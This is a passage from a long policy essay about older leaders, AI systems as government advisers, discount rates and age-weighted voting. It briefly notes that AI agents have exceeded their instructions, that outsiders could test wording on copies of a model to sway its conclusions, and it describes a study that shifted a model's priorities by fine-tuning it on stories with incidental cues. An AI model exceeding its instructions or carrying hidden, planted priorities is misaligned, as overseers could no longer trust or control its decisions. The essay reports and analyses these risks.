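One problem with the comparison is that it sets what a model says against what presidents do. A president may also sound reasonable in an essay about a war, but then has to act on incomplete intelligence, with allies who want different things and an election in the autumn. A fair test would either compare the model's answers with presidents' answers or put the model under the same pressure. The model might make better decisions, because it wouldn't need to win elections and some pressures on presidents make their decisions worse. But lobbyists and foreign governments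 would have good reason to look for wording that changes its conclusions, and they could test that wording thousands of times on a copy of the model before trying it on the real one.

Companies train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so the answers will probably seem reasonable whether or not the models would act well with real power. AI agents have sometimes gone beyond their instructions, even though the same models can produce sensible explanations of why they shouldn't.

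Someone also has to notice that a decision is needed and choose which options to consider, which is much of a minister's job. A user who asks a model whether to build a dam or a wind farm has already done both.

Even perfect answers to factual questions would leave disagreements about which goals to pursue. Bentham's Bulldog gives an example from population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people. Totalism holds that the best population is the one with the greatest total welfare. Critical-level theories hold that an extra life makes things better only if its welfare is above some threshold. Suppose one future has 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 each, another has 1,000 billion people with a welfare of 2 each, and the threshold is 5. Under totalism, the second future is better because its total welfare is twice as high, but under a critical-level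 theory the first is better because every life in the second falls below the threshold.

| | 10 billion people at 100 | 1,000 billion people at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 1,000 billion | 2,000 billion |
| Critical-level theory | 950 billion | −3,000 billion |

Even if they agree on every forecast, a totalist should choose the second future, while a critical-level theorist should regard it as worse than having no people at all.

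Bentham's Bulldog knows this, and so wants to hand decisions only to AI systems that are also very good at moral philosophy. The essay's suggested ways to check that ability are surveying professional philosophers and designing philosophy benchmarks. A commenter on the essay at Forethought had asked an AI system to criticise it, and the system's first objection was that there is no agreed test for moral truth. Examiners would need to know the solution to population ethics already to confirm that a system had found it.

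That seems too strong. Philosophers can recognise a good argument for a view they reject, and they can spot a contradiction without knowing the right answer, so they could identify a system that reasons badly. But they could not tell which of two careful systems was right if only one of them arrived at totalism. The most important choice in the essay is of this kind, so the test would be weakest there.

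### AI systems as advisers

If AI systems are good at working out how to reach goals but unproven at choosing them, the obvious arrangement is for them to advise the people who decide. AI advice is cheap and fast. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the firm FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that this difference could matter more than accuracy. A single probability rarely tells a decision-maker what to do. A minister who hears that a dam has a 30% chance of silting up by 2060 will want to know why, and whether a different site would be better. Convening experts for each question is often too slow and expensive, but an AI adviser can answer dozens in an afternoon.

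People may not make good use of the advice AI systems give them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while teams did relatively well at creating things, such as text. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

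The two cases differ because a person with an AI adviser has to decide when to follow it, and someone who is already good at the task can more easily recognise its mistakes. Suppose the adviser is right 90% of the time and the person 80%, and the person overrules it in a quarter of cases without any idea which ones it got wrong. Each overruling replaces a 90% chance of being right with an 80% chance, so the pair are right 87.5% of the time. They can only do better than the adviser alone if the person can tell when it is wrong. This fits the broader pattern in the meta-analysis, where teams tended to gain when people were better than the AI on their own and to lose when the AI was better.

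Over-reliance is the opposite mistake, in which people accept advice they should have rejected. An official who checks a hundred recommendations and finds nothing wrong will probably check the next hundred less carefully. This is understandable, because if the adviser is right 99% of the time, most of the checking is wasted effort. But the official also gets less practice at doing the analysis unaided, and may no longer know how to catch a serious error when one occurs.

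The experiments in the meta-analysis ended in 2023, so their AI systems were much weaker than today's. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a later study of 991 participants, in which people with an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo forecast 24% to 28% more accurately than a control group. The control group used a less advanced model that gave no numerical forecasts. Both groups had an AI assistant, so the comparison doesn't show whether people added anything to the better one. Top forecasters now use AI for much of their research. Riviere treats Mantic's system like another professional forecaster, and Good Judgment says it always keeps humans involved in its client work.

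As AI systems improve, they will more often outperform the people they work with, and the pattern in the meta-analysis suggests that human involvement will then tend to reduce accuracy. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to giving an amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, which would not improve them. The comparison works well for decisions where, as in chess, everyone agrees on what counts as winning. It is less persuasive for public decisions, because a minister who rejects an AI's plan may fully understand it and want something else.

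A human veto can also be useful even if the person who holds it is less accurate than the AI system. A chess player who rejects a move must immediately make another, but a government that rejects a repository can usually reconsider it in five years. Suppose an AI system approves a hundred irreversible projects, two of which would be disasters, and a human panel stops one of the disasters along with ten good projects. Although ten of the panel's eleven vetoes were wrong, they did more good than harm if the good projects were delayed by only a few years and the disaster would have poisoned a river for centuries. The same panel would do harm if it reviewed decisions about an epidemic, where delay can be as irreversible as action.

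### When many institutions follow one model

A ministry that uses a good AI adviser may make fewer mistakes, but if every ministry uses the same adviser, they will tend to make the same ones.

Suppose a hundred pension funds each have a 5% chance of badly underestimating how long people will live. If their errors are independent, about five funds will get into trouble, and the other ninety-five can help them. Now suppose all hundred adopt the same model, which has a 2% chance of making that error. The expected number of failures falls from five to two, so each fund has a good reason to switch. But there is now a 2% chance that all hundred fail together, which was practically impossible before. For decisions that last decades, this can be a bad trade, because a society recovers from a failure by relying on the parts that did not fail.

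Asking more advisers helps less than one might think if their errors are correlated. If each of *n* advisers makes errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Averaging the judgments of more advisers reduces the effect of their independent errors but not of the errors they share. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average of a hundred advisers is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones.

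People who build forecasting bots already look for models that make different errors. *AI forecasting in 2026* recommends combining three to seven varied runs across different families of models, and describes two teams that included xAI's Grok because its errors were less correlated with those of other models. In Metaculus's spring tournament, combinations of two to ten bots scored around −2 against the Pros, compared with −4.51 for the top bot alone, though the difference could be noise. Larger groups did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Much of that drop probably comes from adding weak bots, so variety is useful only among advisers that are each good.

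Human institutions make shared mistakes too. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks relied on the same few agencies to rate mortgage securities, and leaders of the same generation may misread a situation in the same way because they remember the same war. AI systems could make this worse, since thousands of offices can use exact copies of one model. But once somebody finds an error, the developer can correct every copy, which isn't possible with human advisers. Finding the error is harder, because people often discover that a policy is mistaken by comparing it with what a neighbouring country did, and they lose that comparison if the neighbour took the same advice.

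Advisers can also become correlated by copying one another. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on trackers of market expectations. If many traders consulted such systems, market prices would partly reflect AI forecasts that were themselves partly based on market prices. Agreement between the two would look like confirmation but add very little information.

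The same difficulty affects one of the safeguards that Bentham's Bulldog proposes. To stop any one company from using a handoff to promote its own interests, governments might require the leading models from several companies to agree on a plan before anyone acts on it. This would protect against a company that had secretly given its model an agenda. It would do much less to prevent mistakes that the models share, and models trained on much the same text are likely to share some.

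## How much weight older leaders and AI systems give to the future

A decision-maker can accurately predict the effects of a dam or a pension reform and still neglect them because they arrive late. Critics of gerontocracy suspect old leaders of doing this because they will not live to see the results. An AI system does not grow old, so one might hope it would weigh the present and the future more evenly. Researchers have tested both ideas, but the tests on politicians are much better than those on AI systems.

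### Fewer years left

The critics rely on a modest assumption, that people pay more attention to problems they expect to live with. An 80-year-old president who neglects a reservoir will probably die before the water runs out, while a 35-year-old will depend on it for decades. Even a president who cares about younger people may neglect the reservoir if more urgent problems always come first.

The *Financial Times* columnist Janan Ganesh worries instead that old leaders are in a hurry. Kellerman, in *No Country for Old Men?*, quotes his view that the problem with them is "not their health…but their incentives". They have little time left to make a mark, and they will not spend decades in retirement suffering for a disaster they caused. A leader who wants to be remembered and has only a few years left might prefer annexing territory to maintaining infrastructure.

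The evidence on war only weakly supports Ganesh, since Bertoli and colleagues found less conflict under older winners of close elections. Hurry might still affect other decisions, such as how fast a leader pushes through an expensive monument.

Old leaders also have reasons to look beyond their own deaths. Cicero's Cato admires old farmers who plant trees for a later generation, and a president with no more elections to fight may care a lot about what historians will write. But historians and the public notice a new bridge more readily than forty years of good drain maintenance. Ganesh thinks the wish to leave a mark also makes old leaders rash, so it can make them look further ahead without improving their choices.

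Grandchildren are a more direct link to the future. A 75-year-old with a five-year-old grandchild in 2026 cares about someone who could live until the end of the century, while a childless 30-year-old may not. But leaders can often protect their own grandchildren without protecting anyone else's. For example, if a coastal city is likely to flood in 2070, a rich family can move to higher ground.

One defence of older leaders is that career ambition is less likely to make them favour the short term. A 45-year-old minister may expect to live another forty years, but also wants to win the next election and then become prime minister. Someone at the end of a career has less to lose by closing a popular but wasteful scheme. If ambition affects decisions more than remaining lifespan does, the younger politician gives less weight to the future.

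### Discounting and personal stakes

The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a benefit counts for less because it comes later. If a benefit *B* arrives in *t* years and the rate is *r*, its present value is

PV = *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Suppose flood defences cost 100 now and will prevent damage worth 500 in 50 years. That benefit is worth about 304 today at a discount rate of 1%, 114 at 3% and 44 at 5%. The project breaks even at about 3.3%, so two ministers who agree about the river, the cost and the damage could still disagree about whether to build if one uses 3% and the other 4%.

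A high rate does not always mean that someone cares little about later people. Economists often split the rate into parts:

*r* = δ + η*g*

Here δ is pure time preference, the amount by which people's welfare counts for less just because they live later. The expected growth rate of consumption is *g*, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Someone who thinks people in 2076 matter as much as people today has a δ of zero. If they expect growth of 2% a year and set η at 1.5, they will still use a discount rate of 3%, because they expect people in 2076 to be much richer. If they expected no growth, they would use a rate of zero.

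Having no personal stake is a separate matter again. The present-value formula counts a benefit whoever receives it, but a completely selfish leader would count it only while alive to enjoy it. Suppose a 30-year-old and a 75-year-old both expect to die at 85, use a rate of 3%, and treat public benefits as their own until then. Each of these projects costs 100 now:

| Benefit | Value counting everyone | Value to the 30-year-old | Value to the 75-year-old |
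|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a year for 50 years | 257 | 257 | 85 |
| 500 after 50 years | 114 | 114 | 0 |
| 500 after 100 years | 26 | 0 | 0 |

The selfish 30-year-old would support the two 50-year projects, while the selfish 75-year-old would reject both, despite collecting ten years of benefits from one of them. Neither has a personal stake in a benefit a century away, so electing the younger leader would not help. Only concern for other people could persuade either of them to pay for it. Even then, a benefit of 500 in a hundred years justifies a cost of 100 only if the discount rate is below about 1.6%.

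### Patience and generosity among ordinary people

Psychologists measure patience by offering people choices such as $50 today or $80 in a year. Theories of ageing disagree about whether older people will be more or less patient. Socioemotional selectivity theory predicts that they will be less patient but more generous, because as people's remaining time shrinks, they turn from future goals towards present ones and from themselves towards others. *Aging and Economic Preferences* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists several theories that predict older people will be more patient. One is that time seems to pass faster as people age, so a year's wait feels shorter.

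In the data, age makes very little difference to patience. *Temporal Discounting Across Adulthood* (Seaman, Abiodun and colleagues, 2022) combined 37 studies with 104,737 participants and found a correlation of −0.068 between age and discounting of delayed rewards, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.170 to 0.035. Older people discounted slightly less, but the interval includes zero, and a correlation of that size accounts for less than half a per cent of the variation between people. The result was the same whether the rewards were real or hypothetical, and whether the delays were days or years. Bagaïni and colleagues later added newer studies and found a correlation of −0.04, which they could distinguish from zero but considered trivial.

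These averages may hide a difference between rich and poor. In *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards*, Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2026) offered 596 people in the United States hypothetical sums of up to $30,000 with delays of up to ten years. Among participants aged 35 and over, discounting fell with age in the lower and middle income groups but not in households earning more than $80,000. The proposed explanation is that being short of money makes people impatient, and that older people cope better with the stress. If so, age should make little difference to the patience of national leaders, because they are rarely short of money.

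Tests that use money may also miss impatience about time. In *Older age is associated with temporal discounting of time use*, Shavit, Anderson and Carstensen (2023) tested 120 people aged 22 to 96 in a laboratory. Older participants discounted more steeply when choosing how to spend their time, but not when choosing about money. An older leader could therefore be patient about savings and still want a project to open this year. However, in *Age differences in the temporal patterns of self-continuity and temporal discounting*, Lu and Loeckenhoff (2024) surveyed 461 adults and found that older people felt more closely connected to their future selves, even over ten years.

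The evidence on generosity is a little more favourable to the old. *Older adults exhibit more altruism than younger adults, meta-analysis finds* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) describes a meta-analysis by Erika Sparrow and colleagues of 16 studies with 1,581 participants. The studies used measures such as donations to charity and willingness to help an experimenter compile pamphlets. Older adults were more altruistic than younger adults, though the difference was smaller for those over 70. Sparrow cautioned that it might be a cohort effect, caused by when people were born rather than how old they are.

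In an analysis limited to decisions about money, with 2,997 participants, Bagaïni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.11 between age and altruism. They judged this trivial too, but the interval ran from 0.01 to 0.21, so a modest effect remains possible. Also, giving to a charity or a stranger today shows generosity to living people but is weak evidence of concern for people born in 2090.

### Politicians in office

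A person who is patient in laboratory tests may still govern impatiently. The tests measure how well participants can wait when they are choosing for themselves and will collect the reward, not how much they care about others. A minister, by contrast, spends public money, and the benefit may go to people who will vote for somebody else.

Ministers also rarely decide alone. *Older adults are relatively more susceptible to impulsive social influence* compared 76 people aged 18 to 36 with 78 people aged 60 to 80. Participants made their own choices, then learned the preferences of two other players, one more patient than they were and one more impulsive. The impulsive player had relatively more influence on the older group. If the same thing happens in government, impatient advisers may soon make a patient old leader less patient.

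*Legislators talk less about the future as they age* (2025) covers several decades of speeches in the Australian Senate, the Canadian and British Houses of Commons and the Irish Dáil. The share of speech about the future fell slowly between the ages of 50 and 65 and faster after that. The researchers controlled for party, parliamentary cohort, period and whether the speaker's side was in government.

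This supports the critics of old leaders, but talk about the future is a weak measure of concern for it. A speech about why a bridge collapsed last year may do more for later generations than a promise to cut taxes next spring. The controls also cannot completely separate growing older from belonging to an older generation, because two members who entered parliament together and speak in the same year can differ in age only if they were born in different years.

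Mayors are easier to study because they control budgets and many of them win narrowly. As in the research on war, economists can compare towns where the younger candidate just won with towns where the older one did. Alesina, Cassidy and Troiano (2015) made this comparison for Italy in *Does a politician's age matter for policy?* Younger and older mayors had similar average spending and revenue over a term, but younger mayors increased both more just before an election. Mayors who did this were also more likely to be re-elected.

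Alesina and colleagues conclude that ambition explains the difference between younger and older mayors better than patience or energy. If younger mayors cared more about the long run, they would have had no reason to concentrate their investment in the year before an election. This is good evidence that having a long career ahead can make a politician focus on the short term.

In Japan, younger mayors appear to invest more in children's long-term welfare than older ones do. McClean (2023), in *Does the Underrepresentation of Young People in Political Institutions Matter*, collected data on 12,191 candidates in 6,371 mayoral elections between 2006 and 2019, and examined close races between a candidate under 50 and an older one, who were 19 years apart on average. Towns that narrowly elected the younger candidate increased their discretionary spending on child welfare by about 36% relative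 to the others, or $192 for each child under 15. Long-term investment, mainly in buildings such as daycare centres, doubled, while short-term spending on child welfare fell by about 23%. Spending on the elderly did not fall.

McClean also interviewed 15 mayors. Younger ones talked about policies that would last 20 or 30 years, while older ones said experience had taught them what a mayor could achieve in a single term. This suggests that the older mayors had a shorter horizon, though they might reasonably call it realism.

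An earlier version of McClean's study, from 2021, also compared mayors aged 70 or over with younger ones, most of whom were in their fifties and sixties. The older mayors did not spend more on the elderly overall, but they moved money within that budget from long-term investment to short-term benefits.

Comparing only close elections makes it unlikely that differences between the towns explain these results. Mandatory spending, which the central government largely controls, did not change with the mayor's age. But the size of the effect is much less certain. The confidence interval for the 36% increase runs from about 6% to 74%, and a less rigorous comparison of all the elections gave an increase of only about 7%.

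Personal circumstances seem to matter as well as time horizons. Child welfare spending rose by about 55% under younger mayors who had children and by 22% under those who did not. One younger mayor told McClean about having trouble finding a daycare place. Such mayors may have been solving a problem they knew. If so, a new nursery is rather weak evidence of concern for people in 2070. Younger mayors also paid for some of the new buildings with bonds, which leaves later taxpayers with part of the bill. That may be fair if those taxpayers also use the buildings.

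The Italian and Japanese results conflict less than they seem to. McClean found no significant effect of a mayor's age on other parts of the budget, and a shift towards nurseries could easily be too small to show up in a town's total spending. Mayors in the two countries also work under different rules. Japanese mayors, for example, have no term limits. McClean also cites research finding that senior Japanese politicians with safe seats were more favourable to long-term tax and trade policies. This fits the Italian emphasis on careers and suggests that a safe seat may lengthen a politician's time horizon as much as youth does.

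### Age or generation

The Brazilian evidence bears most directly on decisions that affect later generations. In *Young Politicians and Long-Term Policy*, Dahis, de las Heras and Saavedra (2023) studied close mayoral elections. They found that deforestation and greenhouse gas emissions fell when a young politician won, with no significant effect on local income. Young mayors also spent more on education and on reducing the municipality's liabilities, and hired more young officials.

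Self-interest could explain some of the drop in emissions under young mayors, since they can expect to live with the results for longer, but most of the benefit goes to people outside the town. Dahis and colleagues think the mayors' generation matters rather than their age. Their generation may, for example, have learned different things at school.

Whether the difference between older and younger leaders is an age effect or a cohort effect changes what replacing old leaders would achieve. Suppose a town replaces a 70-year-old mayor with a 35-year-old in 2026 to protect its forest. If the new mayor cares about the forest because of their youth (an age effect), that concern will fade, and by 2061 the town will need another young mayor. An age limit would keep working for as long as the town kept it. If the new mayor cares because of the generation they were born into (a cohort effect), they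 will still want to protect the forest at 70. An age limit would then replace them with someone from a generation born in 2026, and nobody knows what that generation will care about.

A cohort effect also means some of the change will happen without reform, as older politicians retire. That may be too slow to save a forest that loggers could clear in ten years. But a cohort effect still weakens the case for permanent age limits, and perhaps for voting reforms meant to make politicians plan further ahead.

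The cohort explanation is still tentative, because close elections alone cannot separate the effects of age from those of generation. Researchers would need to compare people of the same age who were born decades apart. Dahis and colleagues themselves take the spending on education and liabilities as a sign that time horizons matter.

### How AI systems choose between sooner and later

An AI system will not retire and has no grandchildren, so it would score zero on every personal stake in the table above. It has neither the selfish reason to neglect the future that critics see in old leaders nor the selfish reason to protect it that they hope for in young ones. Any weight it gives to future people must come from its training, its instructions or its owner's aims, and all three could favour the present. People alive today write the instructions and rate the answers during training, and a company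 that needs to earn money this year has little commercial reason to check how much weight its model gives to people living in 2076.

Researchers have given language models much the same tests that psychologists give people. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and other sums after one to sixty months, then calculated how quickly the value each model placed on money fell with delay. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, the value fell quickly at first and more slowly later, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting that people also tend to show.

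Hyperbolic discounting can lead decision-makers to abandon their own plans. In a simple version, a benefit *B* that is *t* years away is valued at *B*/(1 + *kt*). Suppose *k* is 0.1, and the choice is between 100 in 10 years and 150 in 16 years. Today the later benefit is worth more, 58 against 50. After ten years the 100 is available immediately, but the 150 is still six years away and worth only 94. A steward who discounted like this might plan to let a forest mature and then cut it down early. This reversal cannot happen with a constant discount rate, because the only delay that affects which benefit is worth more is the six-year gap between them.

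*Utility Engineering* treats the hyperbolic discount curve as a sign that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The curve flattens over long periods, but the remaining weight depends on the discount parameter *k*, and a model with a high *k* would give very little weight to people in 2076.

The researchers also excluded models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a similar test with later rewards of roughly $25, $55 and $85. A consistent chooser should wait more often when the reward for waiting is larger or the delay is shorter. Several models did not reliably follow this pattern when steered towards sadness.

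Some answers also look extremely impatient. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) gives an example in which the chooser prefers 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, and agrees to wait only when the earlier sum falls to 16 cents. Taken literally, that implies a discount rate of more than 1,500% a year, which makes a benefit fifty years away practically worthless.

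The model's answer about 20 cents is not good evidence that it would let a dam collapse. Wan and colleagues found that people discount small sums more steeply than large ones. The model also has no use for 20 cents, so its answer may mostly imitate how people choose, and its explanation refers to a common pattern in how people balance time and value.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) sets a more demanding standard for attributing a discount rate to a model. It requires first fitting a curve to the model's choices, checking that the curve is stable in different contexts and comparing it with human choices. The researchers also used questions that a model can answer with a single token, a small unit of text, so that they could change its internal activity and see how its choice changed. If such methods become reliable, an owner might be able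 to adjust a model's patience without retraining it.

### Shifting a model's priorities with stories

A model's choices about money are weak evidence of what it would do for future generations. *Story Imprinting* (2026) examined that question more directly by giving GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, extra training on 6,000 short stories. In each story, one human character argued either for safeguarding future generations or for helping people alive today. The character's university appeared only as a background detail, such as a Yale sweatshirt or a cup with a Wichita State logo.

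In one set of stories, characters from elite universities defended the future and characters from other universities defended the present. A second set reversed this, and a third assigned the universities at random. The researchers then asked the model 16 open questions about moral priorities and 24 questions in which it had to choose between fictional charities.

| Extra training | Future-focused answers to open questions | Choice of the future-focused charity |
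|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters defend the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters defend the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

Changing which characters wore the Yale sweatshirt raised the share of future-focused answers from about a fifth to more than half. The researchers suggest that the model represents its assistant character as similar to people from elite universities, and so picks up more of their views.

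The stories with random universities may be more worrying. They hardly changed the model's answers to open questions, but they raised its preference for the future-focused charity from 16% to 69%. A developer could cause a shift like this by accident and miss it by checking only the model's answers to open questions.

Reading the training text might not reveal the problem either. In another experiment, the researchers trained a different model, Kimi-K2.6, on stories whose characters showed through body language, but never said, whether they liked working on spreadsheets. The model later chose spreadsheet tasks 66% of the time if the characters had seemed to like them and 16% if they had seemed to dislike them.

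The question sets were small, and GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model. Developers also normally train models on far more varied text than 6,000 stories about one dispute, so a single document should have much less influence. Still, the results make it hard to treat a model's stance on the long term as a considered view, since irrelevant details can change it so easily.

### Who would set the rate

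If a government used an AI system to choose between flood defences, somebody would have to decide whether to use a discount rate of 3% or 5%. Otherwise the model would apply whatever weighting of the future it had picked up in training. A stated rate is better because opponents can see it, redo the calculation and object.

Splitting the discount rate into δ + η*g* also shows where an AI adviser could help. Growth over the next fifty years, *g*, is a matter of fact, though hard to predict, and a good forecasting system might improve the estimate. But δ is a judgement about how much people who live later should count, and η is partly a judgement about how much more a gain matters to the poor than to the rich. AI developers have no more standing to settle these judgements for the public than copper experts have to decide what risk of a leak at Onkalo is acceptable.

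The people who might set the discount rate also have their own interests. A ministry that wants flood defences can argue for a low rate, while a treasury that wants to save money can argue for a high one. Raising the rate from 3% to 4% cuts the value of the benefit in the earlier example from 114 to 70, which is enough to stop the project. Governments can already choose a rate that suits them when they work with human economists, but an AI system that applied the same rate across every ministry would affect far more decisions. An 80-year-old leader who wants quick results could also instruct the system to prioritise the next five years.

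Setting the discount rate to zero would not solve the problem, because a benefit of 101 in the year 3000 would then outweigh a cost of 100 today. A tiny improvement that lasted forever would outweigh any finite sacrifice by people alive now, including the very poor. A present-focused character in *Story Imprinting* complains that planning for hypothetical populations means "stacking uncertainty on uncertainty". This is a fair objection to relying on forecasts for the year 3000, even if the people living then matter as much as people today.

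One advantage of AI systems over ministers is that outsiders can test them thoroughly. A regulator could give a model a thousand invented fifty-year decisions, calculate the discount rate its choices imply and compare it with the official one, but no minister would agree to such a long test. The test should use choices as close as possible to the real ones, because GPT-4.1's answers to open questions were a poor guide to which charity it picked. The regulator would also have to repeat the test for every new version of the model, since a fifty-year plan would outlast many versions and each could have different priorities that nobody chose.

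## Giving younger and unborn people a say through human institutions

A country can give the future more weight in its decisions by giving younger people more votes or seats, or by appointing someone to speak for people not yet born. Several countries have tried modest versions of these reforms. In 2026 the legal historian Samuel Moyn proposed going much further in the United States, and most reviewers who answered him were hostile.

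### Moyn's case against elder power

In *Gerontocracy in America* (2026), Moyn argues that the age of politicians is the smaller part of the problem, because politicians depend on voters and donors who are old too. The median American voter is about 52, rising to 55 or 56 when there is no presidential contest and 65 in primaries, where parties choose their candidates. The most common donor age can be as high as 70. Primaries decide about 90% of seats in the House of Representatives, according to The New Republic's review of the book, and people over 65 vote in them at six times the rate of people under 34.

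Moyn finds the same imbalance in wealth. Over roughly two decades around the year 2000, the median net worth of households headed by someone over 65 rose by 42%, while the wealth of those headed by someone aged 18 to 34 fell by 68%. The median homebuyer was barely 30 in 1981 and 53 in 2022. Older homeowners also attend the local meetings that block new housing.

Moyn considers this unfair as well as bad for long-run policy. Young people pay to support the old, wait for jobs and inheritances that the old hold on to, and live under governments that their elders choose. His remedies include age limits for office, a return to mandatory retirement, extra weight for young people's votes, curbs on older donors and the abolition of the Senate. He would also tax wealth so that it passes to younger people sooner. In exchange, the state would guarantee older people care until they die, since Moyn thinks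 many of them cling to jobs and savings for fear of destitution.

Reviewers mostly accept the figures on voting. Andrews (2026), in *The Last Boomer Revolution*, calls Moyn's numbers compelling, though she is a conservative who rejects nearly all of his conclusions. She blames the baby boomers, who she says were just as harmful when they were young, and argues that the country should outlast that one generation and leave its constitution alone. Commonplace's *What Not to Do About Gerontocracy* also blames the boomers and warns that government by the young would be worse.

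Andrews is describing a cohort effect, which would weaken the case for permanent rules. But her argument works better against Moyn's complaints about what older voters want than against his figures on how often they vote. In the 1970s, when the boomers were young, Americans over 65 already voted at higher rates than people in their early twenties, so the gap will probably persist after the boomers are gone.

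The evidence on wealth is weaker than it looks. The New Republic's reviewer points out that the richest fifth of older households hold nearly 90% of the group's wealth. Many of the others own a modest home and little else, and nearly half of older households can't cover basic living costs, according to the National Council on Aging. The review in City Journal is much more optimistic, noting that the median disposable income of Americans over 65 was the highest among 24 rich countries in 2019. The two reviewers disagree about how hard old age is for a typical American, but the concentration of wealth at the top is a problem for Moyn either way, because a tax or voting rule that applies to everyone over 70 would affect poor retirees as well as rich ones.

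Several critics say that age explains little about the institutions Moyn wants to reform. Franklin Roosevelt proposed adding a Supreme Court justice for every sitting justice who stayed on past 70, yet the oldest at the time, Louis Brandeis, was one of the court's leading liberals. Andrews takes Roosevelt's plan as evidence that complaints about old judges are often really complaints about their decisions. Noah Berlatsky, reviewing the book for Washington Monthly (2026), makes a similar point about the Senate, whose main defect is that it gives small states as many seats as large ones, which would still be true if every senator were forty.

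The offer of more generous benefits drew criticism mainly from the right. Andrews says that entitlements for the elderly already take 40% of the federal budget, and Richard Hanania finds it inconsistent to complain that the old are too rich and then propose to give them more. City Journal adds that young workers would pay for much of this through higher payroll taxes. Moyn could answer that older people would receive the benefits in exchange for giving up power, but such a bargain is hard to enforce. The state would have to start funding care before it knew whether older people would give up any power, and they could accept the care and keep voting against the rest of the bargain.

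### What weighted votes would do

Age-weighted voting is the most contested of Moyn's remedies. According to Andrews, a vote from someone in their twenties would count seven times, from someone in their thirties six times, and so on down to once for someone in their eighties. The idea predates Moyn's book. Marginal Revolution's *Age-Weighted Voting?* (2019) discusses a scheme by the philosopher William MacAskill, who suggested weights roughly proportional to life expectancy, starting with six votes for people aged 18 to 27.

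The effect depends heavily on turnout. In an invented electorate, people in their twenties make up 15% of adults, and the later decades make up 17%, 16%, 16%, 18%, 12% and 6% in turn. If everyone votes, people aged sixty and over have 36% of the votes under equal voting and about 19% under Moyn's scale. In practice, older people vote more. Klemperer's *An egalitarian answer to gerontocracy* cites an estimate by the polling firm Ipsos that people aged 65 and over were almost twice as likely to vote as people under 25 in Britain's 2024 election. If turnout in the invented electorate rises by ten points a decade, from 40% among people in their twenties to 80% among everyone aged sixty and over, the rounded shares of the vote are as follows.

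| | Under 40 | 40 to 59 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| Equal votes, unequal turnout | 23% | 32% | 45% |
| Moyn's scale, unequal turnout | 37% | 37% | 27% |
| Moyn's scale, everyone votes | 48% | 33% | 19% |

With turnout like this, even a weight of seven would give people under forty a share of the vote only slightly larger than their share of the adult population, because much of its effect would be to make up for how few of them vote.

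Klemperer therefore prefers compulsory voting, with a small fine for people who don't vote, as in Australia and Belgium. In the example, this would cut the over-sixties' share of the vote from 45% to 36%, half the reduction that Moyn's scale achieves, without making anyone's vote count for less. Keisling (2026), in *Older Voters Dominate Elections to an Alarming Degree*, also sees low turnout among younger people as the main problem, and The New Republic's reviewer thinks Moyn gives up too quickly on mobilising them.

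One argument for weighted votes does not depend on turnout. In *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, Angell (2024) starts from the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. Angell argues that if people get a say because they are affected, those who are affected more should get a greater say. Suppose five friends are choosing a film, and one of them has nightmares for days after watching romantic comedies. Most people would let her preference count for more.

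Angell next argues that younger people have more at stake in an election. The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends equal votes by arguing that citizens share a common world, in which taxes, schools, hospitals and roads are so entangled that everyone has a roughly equal stake. Angell accepts the entanglement but says it makes stakes equal only among people who live with the results for equally long. Someone who dies two years into a parliament's term misses half of what it does. Many laws are hard for later parliaments to undo, so an election's effects continue well beyond the next one, and a 25-year-old will live with more of them than a 75-year-old. Angell claims only a presumption in favour of weighting votes, because time is an imperfect measure of how much a decision matters to someone.

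The measure seems to me the weak point of the argument, or would seem so to anyone who lives on a state pension.

A cut of a third might ruin an 80-year-old's last eight years, while a 25-year-old could have decades to adjust, yet counting the years each has left treats the younger person as far more affected. The principle also has awkward results within a single age group. Angell accepts that it gives terminally ill people less voting power, and Berlatsky asks whether Moyn's reasoning would treat Black Americans as old sooner because they die younger on average.

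Other critics object to unequal votes of any kind. Berlatsky mentions the three-fifths compromise, under which the American constitution counted an enslaved person as three-fifths of a free one when allotting House seats. Klemperer compares Moyn's plan with plural voting, which John Stuart Mill advocated and which gave some British graduates and business owners an extra vote until 1950. He argues that such schemes are designed to produce a particular result rather than to find out what the people want. The Week's *When should a young person's vote count for more* (2024) notes that most democracies already depart from equality, since a voter in Wyoming has far more influence over the Senate than a voter in California. But that is at least as good a reason to fix the Senate as to make votes unequal in another way.

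In *Too old to vote?*, Poama and Volacu reject both versions of the idea. They conclude that equal opportunity for influence can't justify taking the vote away from older people, and that age-weighting is nearly unworkable and would not hold up across different political conditions. The scheme also faces a political obstacle, because in the example above, people over sixty cast 45% of the votes in any election that might introduce it.

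### Fairness over a whole life

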